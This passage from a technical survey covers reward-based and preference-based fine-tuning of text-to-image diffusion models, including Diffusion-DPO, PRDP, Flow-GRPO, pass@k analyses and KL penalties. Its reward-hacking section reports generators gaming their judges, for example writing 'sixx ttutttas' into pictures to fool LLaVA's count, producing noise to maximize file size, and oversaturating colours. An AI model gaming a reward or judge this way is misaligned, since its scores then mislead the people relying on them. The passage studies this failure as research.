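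AlignProp has the better evidence on prompt following because its raters answered separate questions about quality and consistency with the text. Each figure below is based on 500 responses.

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for prompt following |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

AlignProp improved prompt following, but in each comparison its lead in quality was larger. Its reward was Human Preference Score v2, which reflects both. DRaFT provides less evidence on prompt following. After long training on a mixture of PickScore, Human Preference Score v2 and the aesthetic predictor, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. The fine-tuned model also added detail when the prompt specified a simpler style.

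### Rewards without a usable gradient

A pass-or-fail check has no useful gradient. If a picture shows one dog and the prompt asks for two, changing the pixels slightly still results in a "fail", so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. A reward based on the number of objects detected has the same problem, because a count changes only in whole numbers.

An object detector's confidence changes smoothly. Clark and colleagues used a detector's summed confidences and box areas to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market and to add strawberries to a bowl of fruit. This works for "more strawberries" or "no people", but summed confidences are a poor measure of "exactly two", since one very confident detection can have the same total as two doubtful ones. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) mentions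 another option, which is to train a differentiable substitute for the reward. The image model can then exploit the substitute's errors as well as those of the original reward.

### From preferences to a denoising loss

*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, by Wallace, Dang and colleagues, introduced Diffusion-DPO, which adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) from language models to diffusion models.

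The derivation starts from the best possible outcome of RLHF with a KL penalty, which is the original model's distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c),$$

where $p^*$ is the ideal trained model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original and $Z(c)$ is a sum over all possible pictures. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, but it is the same for every picture made from a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(c)$ cancels. For a preferred picture $x^w$ and a rejected picture $x^l$, the loss becomes

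$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right).$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the preferred picture relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. The diffusion model itself serves as the reward model.

For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished picture is again intractable, so Wallace and colleagues replace it with the probability of the whole chain of latents, much as *DPOK* did for its KL penalty. They then use Jensen's inequality, which relates a function of an average to the average of the function, to show that a loss computed one step at a time is an upper bound on the loss for the whole chain. Training can therefore use a single random step for each pair. The bound still requires the chain that the model would have followed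 to reach a given picture, which is impractical to sample, so they approximate it by adding noise to the finished picture in the ordinary way. Because of this approximation, the final loss is not strictly a bound.

After these replacements, only denoising errors remain. For a picture with added noise $\epsilon$, let

$$D(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 .$$

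$D$ is negative if the model in training denoises the picture better than the frozen copy does, and positive if it does worse. With constant factors absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

$$L=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D(x^w)-D(x^l)]\big)\big].$$

Take a pair for "two green dogs in a city" in which a user preferred the picture with both dogs, and set $\beta=10$.

| | Preferred picture | Rejected picture |
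|---|---|---|
| Error of the frozen copy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Error of the model in training | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| $D$ | −0.05 | +0.02 |

The difference $D(x^w)-D(x^l)$ is −0.07. Multiplying by −10 gives 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)\approx0.67$, so the loss is about 0.40. At the start of training, the two models are identical, both values of $D$ are zero and the loss is 0.69, so the model has made progress on this pair. Wallace and colleagues found that values of $\beta$ between 2,000 and 5,000 worked well, so in practice much smaller differences in error have the same effect.

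The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $D$, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both pictures. For example, if the model's errors were 0.52 on the preferred picture and 0.60 on the rejected one, the loss would fall to 0.15.

### SDXL and 851,293 pairs

In the main experiment, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on a larger version of Pick-a-Pic, which had 851,293 pairs covering 58,960 prompts after they removed ties. They trained the model on 16 A100 processors.

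Five hired raters then compared each pair of pictures from the tuned and original models, and the majority decided the winner. They said which picture they preferred given the prompt, which was more visually appealing regardless of the prompt, and which fitted the text better. On the first question, the tuned model won 70.0% of comparisons on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 test prompts, and 64.7% on the 3,200 prompts of the Human Preference Score v2 benchmark.

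Wallace and colleagues describe the win rates on PartiPrompts for visual appeal and prompt following as similar to the win rate for general preference. The prompt-following result is direct evidence that people thought the tuned model's pictures followed their prompts better. But raters were choosing which of two pictures fitted better, so a win doesn't mean that the picture was correct or that the other one left anything out. All the original SDXL pictures in the paper's examples already satisfied their prompts to some degree. Since the tuned model's pictures also looked better, some raters may have judged their content generously.

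The tuned model also beat the full SDXL system, which adds a second network to refine details. It won 69% of general-preference comparisons on PartiPrompts, although it has only 3.5 billion parameters and the full system has 6.6 billion.

Most of the Pick-a-Pic pictures came from models weaker than the final version of SDXL. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on only the preferred pictures, it got worse. The same training improved the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5, which won 55.5% of comparisons with its original version. A stronger model gets worse when it imitates a weaker model's best pictures, but it can still learn from the difference between good and bad ones, so old preference data remains useful.

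### Letting a scoring network choose

Wallace and colleagues also used existing networks to label the better picture in each pair, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on those labels. The model trained on PickScore's labels won 63.3% of general-preference comparisons against the original model on PartiPrompts, while the one trained on the Pick-a-Pic users' own choices won 59.8%. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices, so relabelling probably removed some careless clicks and personal quirks.

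What improved depended on which network labeled the pairs. Labels from PickScore or Human Preference Score v2 raised automatic scores for both looks and prompt following. CLIP's labels mainly improved the match with the text, while the aesthetic predictor's labels raised the score for looks but worsened that match. This variant needs a scorer again, but not its gradient, because the scorer only has to rank two pictures. For example, a pass-or-fail detector could label every pair in which exactly one picture shows two dogs.

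### PRDP: predicting the difference between two rewards

A ranking discards information about how much better one picture is. Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *PRDP*, keep that information by combining DPO's algebra with an ordinary reward model. Their method, proximal reward difference prediction, uses the fact that for the ideal model and any two chains $a$ and $b$ from one prompt,

$$\log\frac{p^*(a\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}-\log\frac{p^*(b\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b\mid c)}=\frac{r(a,c)-r(b,c)}{\beta}.$$

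Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4 and $\beta=0.5$, the right side is 1.6. The factor by which the model changes the first chain's probability should then be about five times the factor for the second, since $e^{1.6}\approx5$. The reward model supplies only scores, so it needn't be differentiable.

The method generates new pictures during training, and like PPO it limits how far each update can move the model. Without this limit, the pictures soon turned into noise. Deng and colleagues report stable training on more than 100,000 prompts. They found DDPO unstable at that scale, which they attribute to the high variance of policy gradients. DanceGRPO's later success with large prompt sets suggests that not all policy gradient methods are unstable at this scale.

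### When preferences go round in a circle

DPO has no separate reward model, but its derivation still assumes that a hidden score explains people's choices. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Such a circle can arise even if every person is consistent. Suppose picture A shows both green dogs in dull light, B shows one beautifully lit dog, and C is a charming cartoon. One person ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score can reproduce all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best it can do is rate the pictures equally and predict an even split for each pair.

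Hu and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two image models. Each is trained to produce pictures that people prefer to the other's, subject to a KL penalty. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its strategy. Without the penalty, a model in the example that always drew A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always drew C. A model that drew each picture a third of the time would win half its comparisons against any opponent.

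In practice, the method, Diff.-NPO, resembles Diffusion-DPO with new pictures and an extra reference point. The model generates eight pictures per prompt, and five scoring networks rank them. The pictures with the best and worst average ranks become the preferred and rejected pair. The loss then compares the model's denoising errors with a blend of errors from the frozen original and the previous version of the model. If those two errors are 0.50 and 0.46, an even blend gives a reference error of 0.48. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an even blend did best overall. Using only the frozen original as the reference makes the method the same as DPO with new pictures.

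The next table shows how often each scoring network preferred the trained SDXL model's pictures to those of the original SDXL on PartiPrompts.

| Scoring network | DPO with new pictures | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 78.0% | 84.9% |
| ImageReward | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| CLIP | 47.3% | 45.8% |

The preference scores rose, but the original model got the higher CLIP score slightly more often than either trained model. CLIP is the only one of the scorers that measures just how well a picture matches its text. It is a crude measure, but these results show little sign that the trained models follow prompts better. The same five networks also selected the training pairs, and no people compared the pictures.

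The experiment doesn't test the objection that motivated it. Each picture's average rank is a single number, so preferences derived from these ranks can't form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The improvement may come from the second reference point, which helps whether or not preferences can be captured by a single score. Testing the objection would require human choices that contain cycles. Cycles matter less for counts and colours, on which people should mostly agree.

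### Choosing between the training routes

The routes differ in what they need from the reward and in whether they train on new pictures.

| Route | Needs a differentiable reward | Needs fresh samples | Main computing cost | Main threat to stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | No | Yes | Generating and scoring many pictures | Noisy updates |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Yes | Yes | Memory for each step the gradient passes through | Exploding gradients and collapse to similar pictures |
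| Diffusion-DPO | No | No | Running two models on both pictures of each pair | Pairs that no longer resemble the model's own pictures |
| PRDP | No | Yes | Generating and scoring pictures, then comparing chains | Updates that are too large |

When a reward is differentiable, training through its gradient saves a lot of time. On the same four A100 processors, AlignProp reached a Human Preference Score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. But DDPO is a policy-gradient method from 2023, and later ones such as MixGRPO need much less computation than their predecessors. The speed also makes it easier to train for too long, because the model can reach a high score before anyone notices that its pictures have started to look alike.

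Diffusion-DPO is the simplest to run, since it needs neither a sampler nor a reward model during training. Wallace and colleagues couldn't get stable improvement from public versions of DDPO on Pick-a-Pic, while their own loss worked on the dataset's full range of prompts. But Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of pictures, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so its data can't show new faults that appear during training. Generating new pairs during training, as Hu and colleagues do, removes that limitation but requires sampling and a scorer to label the pairs.

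Methods that don't need the reward's gradient are better suited to exact requirements such as a count, because they can use a detector's pass-or-fail output directly. They still need the image model to get the count right sometimes. If a prompt asks for two dogs and every image shows one, all the images get the same score, so a policy gradient method has no better image to reinforce and DPO has no preference pair to train on.

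## What the training adds, skill by skill

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Because that score measures how often a single picture is right, the model may have acquired abilities it lacked, or it may now produce at the first attempt what it used to produce after several. In the second case, a user could get much the same benefit from the original model by generating more pictures and keeping the best, as Lee and colleagues did when they kept 4 of 16.

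Zhang and Liu tested this on the public Flow-GRPO model, one GenEval skill at a time. They took the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which is in Flow-GRPO's training set, and generated 32 pictures per prompt with each model, the original and the trained, using the same 32 seeds for both. They counted a picture as correct only if it received the full training reward, which requires exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule usually allows extra objects. The average success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.91 under the strict rule, and from 0.64 to 0.94 under the official rule, close to the published scores.

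### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ pictures for a prompt is correct. If $m$ of $n$ pictures are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ pictures that contain no correct one. Suppose 5 of 32 pictures are correct. Then pass@1 is 5/32, or about 0.16, while

$$\text{pass@}8=1-\frac{\binom{27}{8}}{\binom{32}{8}}\approx1-0.21=0.79 .$$

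A model that gets a prompt right about one time in six will usually produce at least one correct picture in eight tries, but someone still has to pick it out.

Zhang and Liu looked for the smallest $k$ at which the original model's pass@k reaches the trained model's pass@1. They call a gain "sharpening" if that $k$ is at most 32 and training raises pass@32 by no more than 0.02. The trained model then succeeds more often, but on prompts that the original could already solve. They call a gain "unlocking" if the original can't reach the trained model's pass@1 even with 32 pictures per prompt, and "mixed" if it fits neither definition.

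| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@32 | Original pictures needed to match one trained picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
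| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

The figure of 31 for all prompts is misleading, because no single skill is anywhere near it.

The first four skills count as sharpening. However, the original model already solved 347 of their 353 prompts within 32 pictures, so there were almost none left for training to unlock. The results show how many fewer pictures the model needs for these skills after training, but they provide very little evidence about whether training could teach a model to count.

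Position is the clear case of unlocking. Zhang and Liu generated 128 pictures with the original model for each position prompt, and its pass@128 was 0.89, below the trained model's success rate with a single picture. The original model can usually draw the objects, but it strongly favors certain arrangements. Given "a dog right of a tie", it drew a dog wearing a tie on most seeds. On the 31 position prompts it never solved in its first 32 attempts, it drew both objects in 28% of the 128 pictures, and only 5% of those pictures had the right arrangement. When the trained model drew both objects, the arrangement was right 98% of the time.

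The comparison Zhang and Liu emphasize most groups prompts by how often the original model solved them in 32 attempts. On the five skills other than position, the trained model averages 31% success on prompts the original never solved and 93% on those it solved 9 to 16 times. On position prompts the figures are 93% and 95%, so the original's success rate hardly matters.

Attribute binding is mixed under the strict rule, though it counts as sharpening under GenEval's official rule. The original model matches the trained model's single-picture success rate when it gets eight tries per prompt. But training also raised pass@32 by 0.08, and the trained model solved nine of the ten prompts that the original never solved, though mostly at low rates. Text rendering, which Zhang and Liu tested on the separate Flow-GRPO model trained with a text reader, is also mixed. Training raised the share of pictures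 with a perfectly spelled string from 19% to 64%, a rate the original matches with 12 tries. But the trained model also correctly rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original never had, and pass@32 rose most for the longest strings.

### How one training run could do both

Zhang and Liu begin their explanation with the fact that GRPO can only use differences among the pictures in a group, all made for the same prompt. For a position prompt, the reward is 1 if both objects are there in the right arrangement, 0.75 if they are there in the wrong one, and 1/3 if one is missing or doubled. If no picture in the group has the right arrangement, the update pushes the model towards drawing both objects but not towards placing them correctly. The model also can't search more widely on a hard prompt, because the sampler fixes the amount of noise in advance. Within a prompt, training can therefore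 only sharpen the model, making its existing successes more common.

But every prompt uses the same network weights. An update on prompt $c$ changes the log-probability of a denoising chain $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau'\mid c')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J(c)$ the average reward on $c$. If the model fails on both prompts for the same reason, such as paying too little attention to "right of", the two gradients point in similar directions, and a success on one prompt helps with the other. Black and colleagues explained their dolphin on a bike in much the same way.

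This should require a fault that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in training. Position meets all three conditions. The original model gets position right in 16% of pictures, and position makes up 41% of the prompts that Flow-GRPO samples. Position is also the skill with the most room to improve, so we can't tell from the public models which of these conditions matters. Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients align.

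Some independent evidence fits their account. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied the same trained model on 398 new prompts. When the reward is pass or fail, the ideal formula for RLHF implies that training only reweights the original model's pictures by a fixed factor, which would raise the odds of success by a similar factor on every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the factor varied between prompts much more than chance would explain. On Zhang and Liu's 31 unsolved position prompts, the odds rose several hundredfold.

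Bhatnagar also had the original and trained models each generate part of the same picture, using 33 prompts on which training had produced large gains. When the trained model did the first 8 of 40 steps and the original did the rest, 89% of the gain remained. Reversing the order kept only 30%. The early steps settle the layout, so a correction to the arrangement of objects should act there.

### Training with some objects left out

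Zhang and Liu trained their own models to see which kind of gain comes first. They used a single graphics processor and only 60 of GenEval's 80 object types. A short run on all skills, with 14,000 pictures, raised pass@1 on unseen prompts from 0.51 to 0.56. Almost all of this gain was sharpening, which extended to the 20 object types left out of training.

A longer run used only position prompts. "Unsolved prompts" in the next table are those the original model never got right in 32 attempts.

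| Pictures used in training | Both objects in training: all prompts | Both objects in training: unsolved prompts | Both objects left out: all prompts | Both objects left out: unsolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 23% | 31% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

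At first the model only got better at prompts it could already solve. Later it began to solve the others, and it improved much faster on those where it had practised with both objects. Practice on the exact prompt made no difference. Of the 59 prompts with familiar objects, nine had never occurred in training, and after 78,000 pictures the model did as well on those nine as on the other fifty. So the model seems to learn to place particular objects before it learns what "left of" means in general.

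These runs were small, with one training seed each and 13 to 17 unsolved prompts per group, and they stopped well short of the public model's performance. The unfamiliar objects might have caught up with more training, since Bhatnagar's data offer some evidence that the skill does carry over to new objects. Some of his prompts name objects that GenEval's detector can't recognize, such as "a crown right of a sunflower". On 19 such position prompts, his automatic judges passed 22% of the original model's pictures and 92% of the fully trained model's.

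### The purple bear

Three colour prompts scored zero across 128 pictures from the original model and 32 from the trained one. For one of them, "a purple bear", both models draw a purple toy, which GenEval's detector classifies as a teddy bear and therefore fails. When Zhang and Liu rescored these pictures with "teddy bear" as the target, they all passed. Many people would accept a purple toy bear, so this looks more like a problem with GenEval's scoring than with the model.

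Flow-GRPO also has a released version trained without the KL penalty. In all 32 pictures, this version draws the purple animal that the detector counts as correct. For "a brown orange", it draws a dried slice, while the other two models draw the fruit in orange. According to Zhang and Liu, the penalty had kept the model's earlier readings of these prompts in place, because training on other prompts gives no reason to change what "bear" means and any drift is penalized.

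Removing the penalty hardly changed the average, which rose from 0.91 to 0.92. But ten prompts did clearly worse than in the original model, compared with one with the penalty. "A cow and a horse" succeeded 9 times in 32 with the original model, 30 times with the penalty and 3 times without it. Without the penalty, every picture also had the same pale background, which the reward doesn't measure.

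Even with the penalty, training made the pictures for a given prompt more alike, which is a drawback for users who want several ideas. Zhang and Liu found that the average distance between the image features of eight pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of this drop comes from removing mistakes, since wrong pictures are wrong in many different ways, but the distance also fell from 0.34 to 0.24 among correct pictures alone. Bhatnagar found the same with another measure, by which 32 pictures from the original model amount to about 4.3 clearly different ones, and 32 from the trained model to about 3.1.

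### What people saw

Zhang and Liu used no human raters. They judged the pictures with the same detector that supplied the training reward, and they studied only one base model and one algorithm. Bhatnagar's study addresses much of this. Three people who had not helped design the study labeled pictures for all 398 prompts without knowing which model had made them. The comparison was between one picture from the trained model and one selected from several that the original model had made. The table gives the original model's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the trained model did better.

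| Who selected the original model's picture | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, from 16 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same, in a second check with new draws | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger vision-language model, from 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Two automatic judges, from 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Two automatic judges, from 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

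Human judgments also show the split between prompts that specify a position and prompts that don't. For prompts without a position, people found a correct picture among three from the original model about as often as they judged a single picture from the trained model correct. For prompts with a position, they found a correct picture among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, compared with 92% for a single picture from the trained model. People saw the original model's pictures for each prompt one after another, which may have made them a little more generous. Both studies used the same trained model, so their results reflect a single training run.

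The size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. In the first check, the selected pictures were 5.5 points behind over all prompts when people judged them. With a detector similar to the training reward as judge, they were 10.8 points behind, because the detector failed more of the original model's correct pictures. With a vision-language model as judge, they were 0.5 points ahead, because it missed many of the same mistakes as the vision-language model that had selected them. Zhang and Liu's detector probably also exaggerates the benefit of training somewhat, but an error of about five points can't explain a gap of 37.

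Bhatnagar also found similar gains in automatic tests of FLUX.1 dev with a Flow-GRPO add-on and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with DiffusionNFT. If the selection is perfect, the best of six pictures from the original FLUX.1 dev matches one picture from the trained version, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it takes five. No person checked these results.

"Unlocking" may still be too strong a word for some prompts. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that only the trained model solved within 128 attempts, but the original model solved ten of them when he gave it 1,024 attempts. A success rate of one in several hundred is still too low to be of practical use. Eight of the ten it still failed combine a position with odd colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

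### Harder prompts

The advantage can disappear on prompts more complicated than those used in training. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) tested four reinforcement learning methods on GenEval 2, whose prompts have up to ten elements. They generated 128 pictures per prompt and calculated the average score of the best picture out of $N$. These are their results for the public Flow-GRPO model.

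| Pictures to choose from | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

When the best picture from each set is compared, the trained model beats the untrained one in small sets, matches it at about 32 pictures and does worse in larger sets. The other three methods show the same reversal. On the longest prompts, training barely improved the first picture and made the best of 128 worse.

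Wang and Ying explain this by ranking each model's pictures for a prompt from worst to best. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the trained model's average lead at rank $u$, from 0 for the worst picture to 1 for the best, its lead with $N$ pictures is

$$A_N=\int_0^1\Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

All ranks count equally when only one picture is generated, but when the best of 32 is chosen, the top tenth of the ranks has 97% of the weight. Training that improves typical pictures but loses a few rare excellent ones will therefore look good at $N=1$ and bad at $N=128$. The loss of variety could well have this effect, since a complicated prompt may need an unusual picture.

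The reversal depends on an automatic score, and the same vision-language model both selects the best picture and grades it. The more pictures there are to choose from, the more likely it is to select one that it mistakenly scores too high. The original model's pictures are more varied, so that model might benefit more from such errors. Bhatnagar used simpler prompts, and on the hard ones his automatic judges still rated the trained model higher with up to 128 pictures. The result also depends on the task. In Wang and Ying's tests, the gains in text rendering shrank with more pictures but stayed positive, and the gains from training on PickScore hardly shrank.

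Wang and Ying also changed the training objective to reward each picture for how much it raises the best score among several. On GenEval 2, their model scored 0.229 with one picture and 0.700 with the best of 128, both higher than the original model's scores.

### Training or generating more pictures

The choice between selection and training depends first on what the prompts require. Under Zhang and Liu's judge, selecting from eight of the original model's pictures recovers only 41% of the training gain on position, but 90% on the other five skills. Selection can also do better than training on tasks that the training left out. Flow-GRPO's training prompts specify a number for only one kind of object at a time. On prompts such as "three books and four bottles", people judged the selected picture correct 37% of the time and the trained model's picture correct 18% of the time.

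The benefit of selection also depends on who does the selecting. A person who looks at three or four pictures anyway gets most of it with little extra effort. An automatic service needs a program to choose, and that program is often the weak point. In Bhatnagar's automatic evaluation, 16 pictures from the original model included a correct one for 76% of prompts, but the vision-language model picked a correct one for only 59%. For lettering, a text-recognition program that is given the requested words chooses well, and its pick from about six of the original model's pictures matches a single picture from the model trained on text.

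Generating 16 pictures and choosing one takes 28.7 seconds per prompt on an A100 processor, compared with 1.75 seconds for one picture from either model. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code repository puts the training at about 2,000 processor-hours. By Bhatnagar's calculation, a service that used the trained model instead of choosing from 16 would save that much time after about 267,000 prompts. A newer method, reported to reach the same GenEval score with far less computation, would make up its training time after about 36,000. Anyone who can use a public trained model doesn't need to do the training.

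Training and selection can also be combined. Selecting from 16 of the trained model's pictures raised its success rate from 68% to 78%, according to the same automatic judges. Selecting from 16 of the original model's pictures reached 59%.

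## When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

A reward covers only part of what people want from a picture, and the network that computes it makes mistakes even about that part. Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Under the stricter definition in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a reward is hackable if some model that maximizes it is worse, by the true standard, than the model was before training. Every reward for pictures is probably hackable in this sense, so what matters is how much a model can gain before it starts to get worse.

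### Writing that fooled the counting judge

In one of the clearest cases, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts for a given number of animals, using the vision-language model LLaVA to judge whether each picture matched its prompt. Stable Diffusion learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One example shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the count, a weakness that typographic attacks exploit, so the problem was visible in the pictures but not in the reward.

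In Black and colleagues' experiment with animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like or artistic during training, although style was not part of the reward. They suggest two possible reasons. Web pictures of animals doing such things are mostly illustrations, so the model may have drifted towards that style. Or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, and so score them higher than equally correct photographs. Only in the second case would the model be exploiting a flaw in the judge, but a user who wanted a photograph is worse off either way.

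The next table adds cases from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, and from He and colleagues.

| What the reward measured | What the model did | How the researchers noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the compressed file (larger is better) | Produced fine noise, until nothing was recognizable | By looking | Black and colleagues |
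| Predicted human rating of looks | Turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings | By looking | Black and colleagues |
| Human Preference Score v2 | Oversaturated the colours | Scores for content fell | Hong and colleagues |
| Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Simplified the scene around the objects | Scores for looks fell | Hong and colleagues |
| Accuracy of lettering | Made noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds | Scores for looks fell | He and colleagues |

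Nobody wants a large file for its own sake, and training on file size ruined the pictures even though file size can be measured exactly. A more accurate judge would therefore not prevent every failure of this kind.

### Distorted objects and combined rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. It isn't a diffusion model, so their results are better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion training. Under every reward they tried, the model produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

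To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one flawed for the same prompt, and checked which picture existing rewards scored higher. With ties counted as half right, Human Preference Score v2 was right 53% of the time, the aesthetic predictor 42% and ImageReward 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs, because it only checks whether an object such as a racket is present, even if the racket is bent.

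Their remedy is an extra reward, ArtifactReward. They show a vision-language model the picture, ask whether it contains unrealistic flaws, and use the probability of "no" as the score. A program improves the wording of the question using about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward gave the picture without such flaws the higher score 80% of the time, but this figure may be too high because its developers tuned it on pictures of the same kind.

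The next table gives results for the larger Janus-Pro model on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, such as which food is traditional at the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o scored the images.

| Rewards used in training | Match with the prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
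| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Both | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Both, plus ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The preference score alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic and slightly worse at following the prompt, though on the smaller Janus-Pro it improved all three. Combining it with the detector did better than either reward alone on every measure, but Hong and colleagues still saw garish colours and malformed objects. ArtifactReward then made the pictures more realistic but less attractive, and did not change how well they matched the prompt.

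Results from a diffusion model also suggest that one reward is not enough. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore alone. PickScore rose, but the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 27.99 to 27.81. Models trained on several rewards had CLIP scores between 28.8 and 29.6.

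But a second reward can slow progress on the first. When He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% lettering accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, lettering improved much more slowly than with lettering accuracy alone. Every reward also adds its own biases. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a study of image models that learn from a critic's corrections, demonstrates this by deliberately biasing the critic toward a certain look, such as sunset light. That look then appears in pictures whose prompts never mentioned it.

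### What a KL penalty costs

He and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a KL penalty by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps in several ways, using GenEval's detector as the reward. They did not use HPSv3, the preference model, in training. Variety is the average distance between the image features of pictures made for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
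| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty preserved looks and variety, but the model gained only 18 points on GenEval instead of 31. (Neither GRPO run divided the advantages by the standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues found encourages hacking.)

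The penalty limited improvement in counting even more. In another experiment, the model trained on prompts for one to nine objects. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a penalty, to 56% with a weak one, and to 41% with one four times as strong.

These comparisons stop every run after the same number of steps. Flow-GRPO's developers reported that the penalty slowed training without lowering the final GenEval score, and the two public Flow-GRPO models that Zhang and Liu compared succeed about equally often. The penalty may therefore mostly add computing time rather than weaken prompt following, at least when it is well chosen. Choosing it also takes a lot of computing time. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion XL still made good pictures at a penalty weight of 10, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at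 that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 processor-hours to try.

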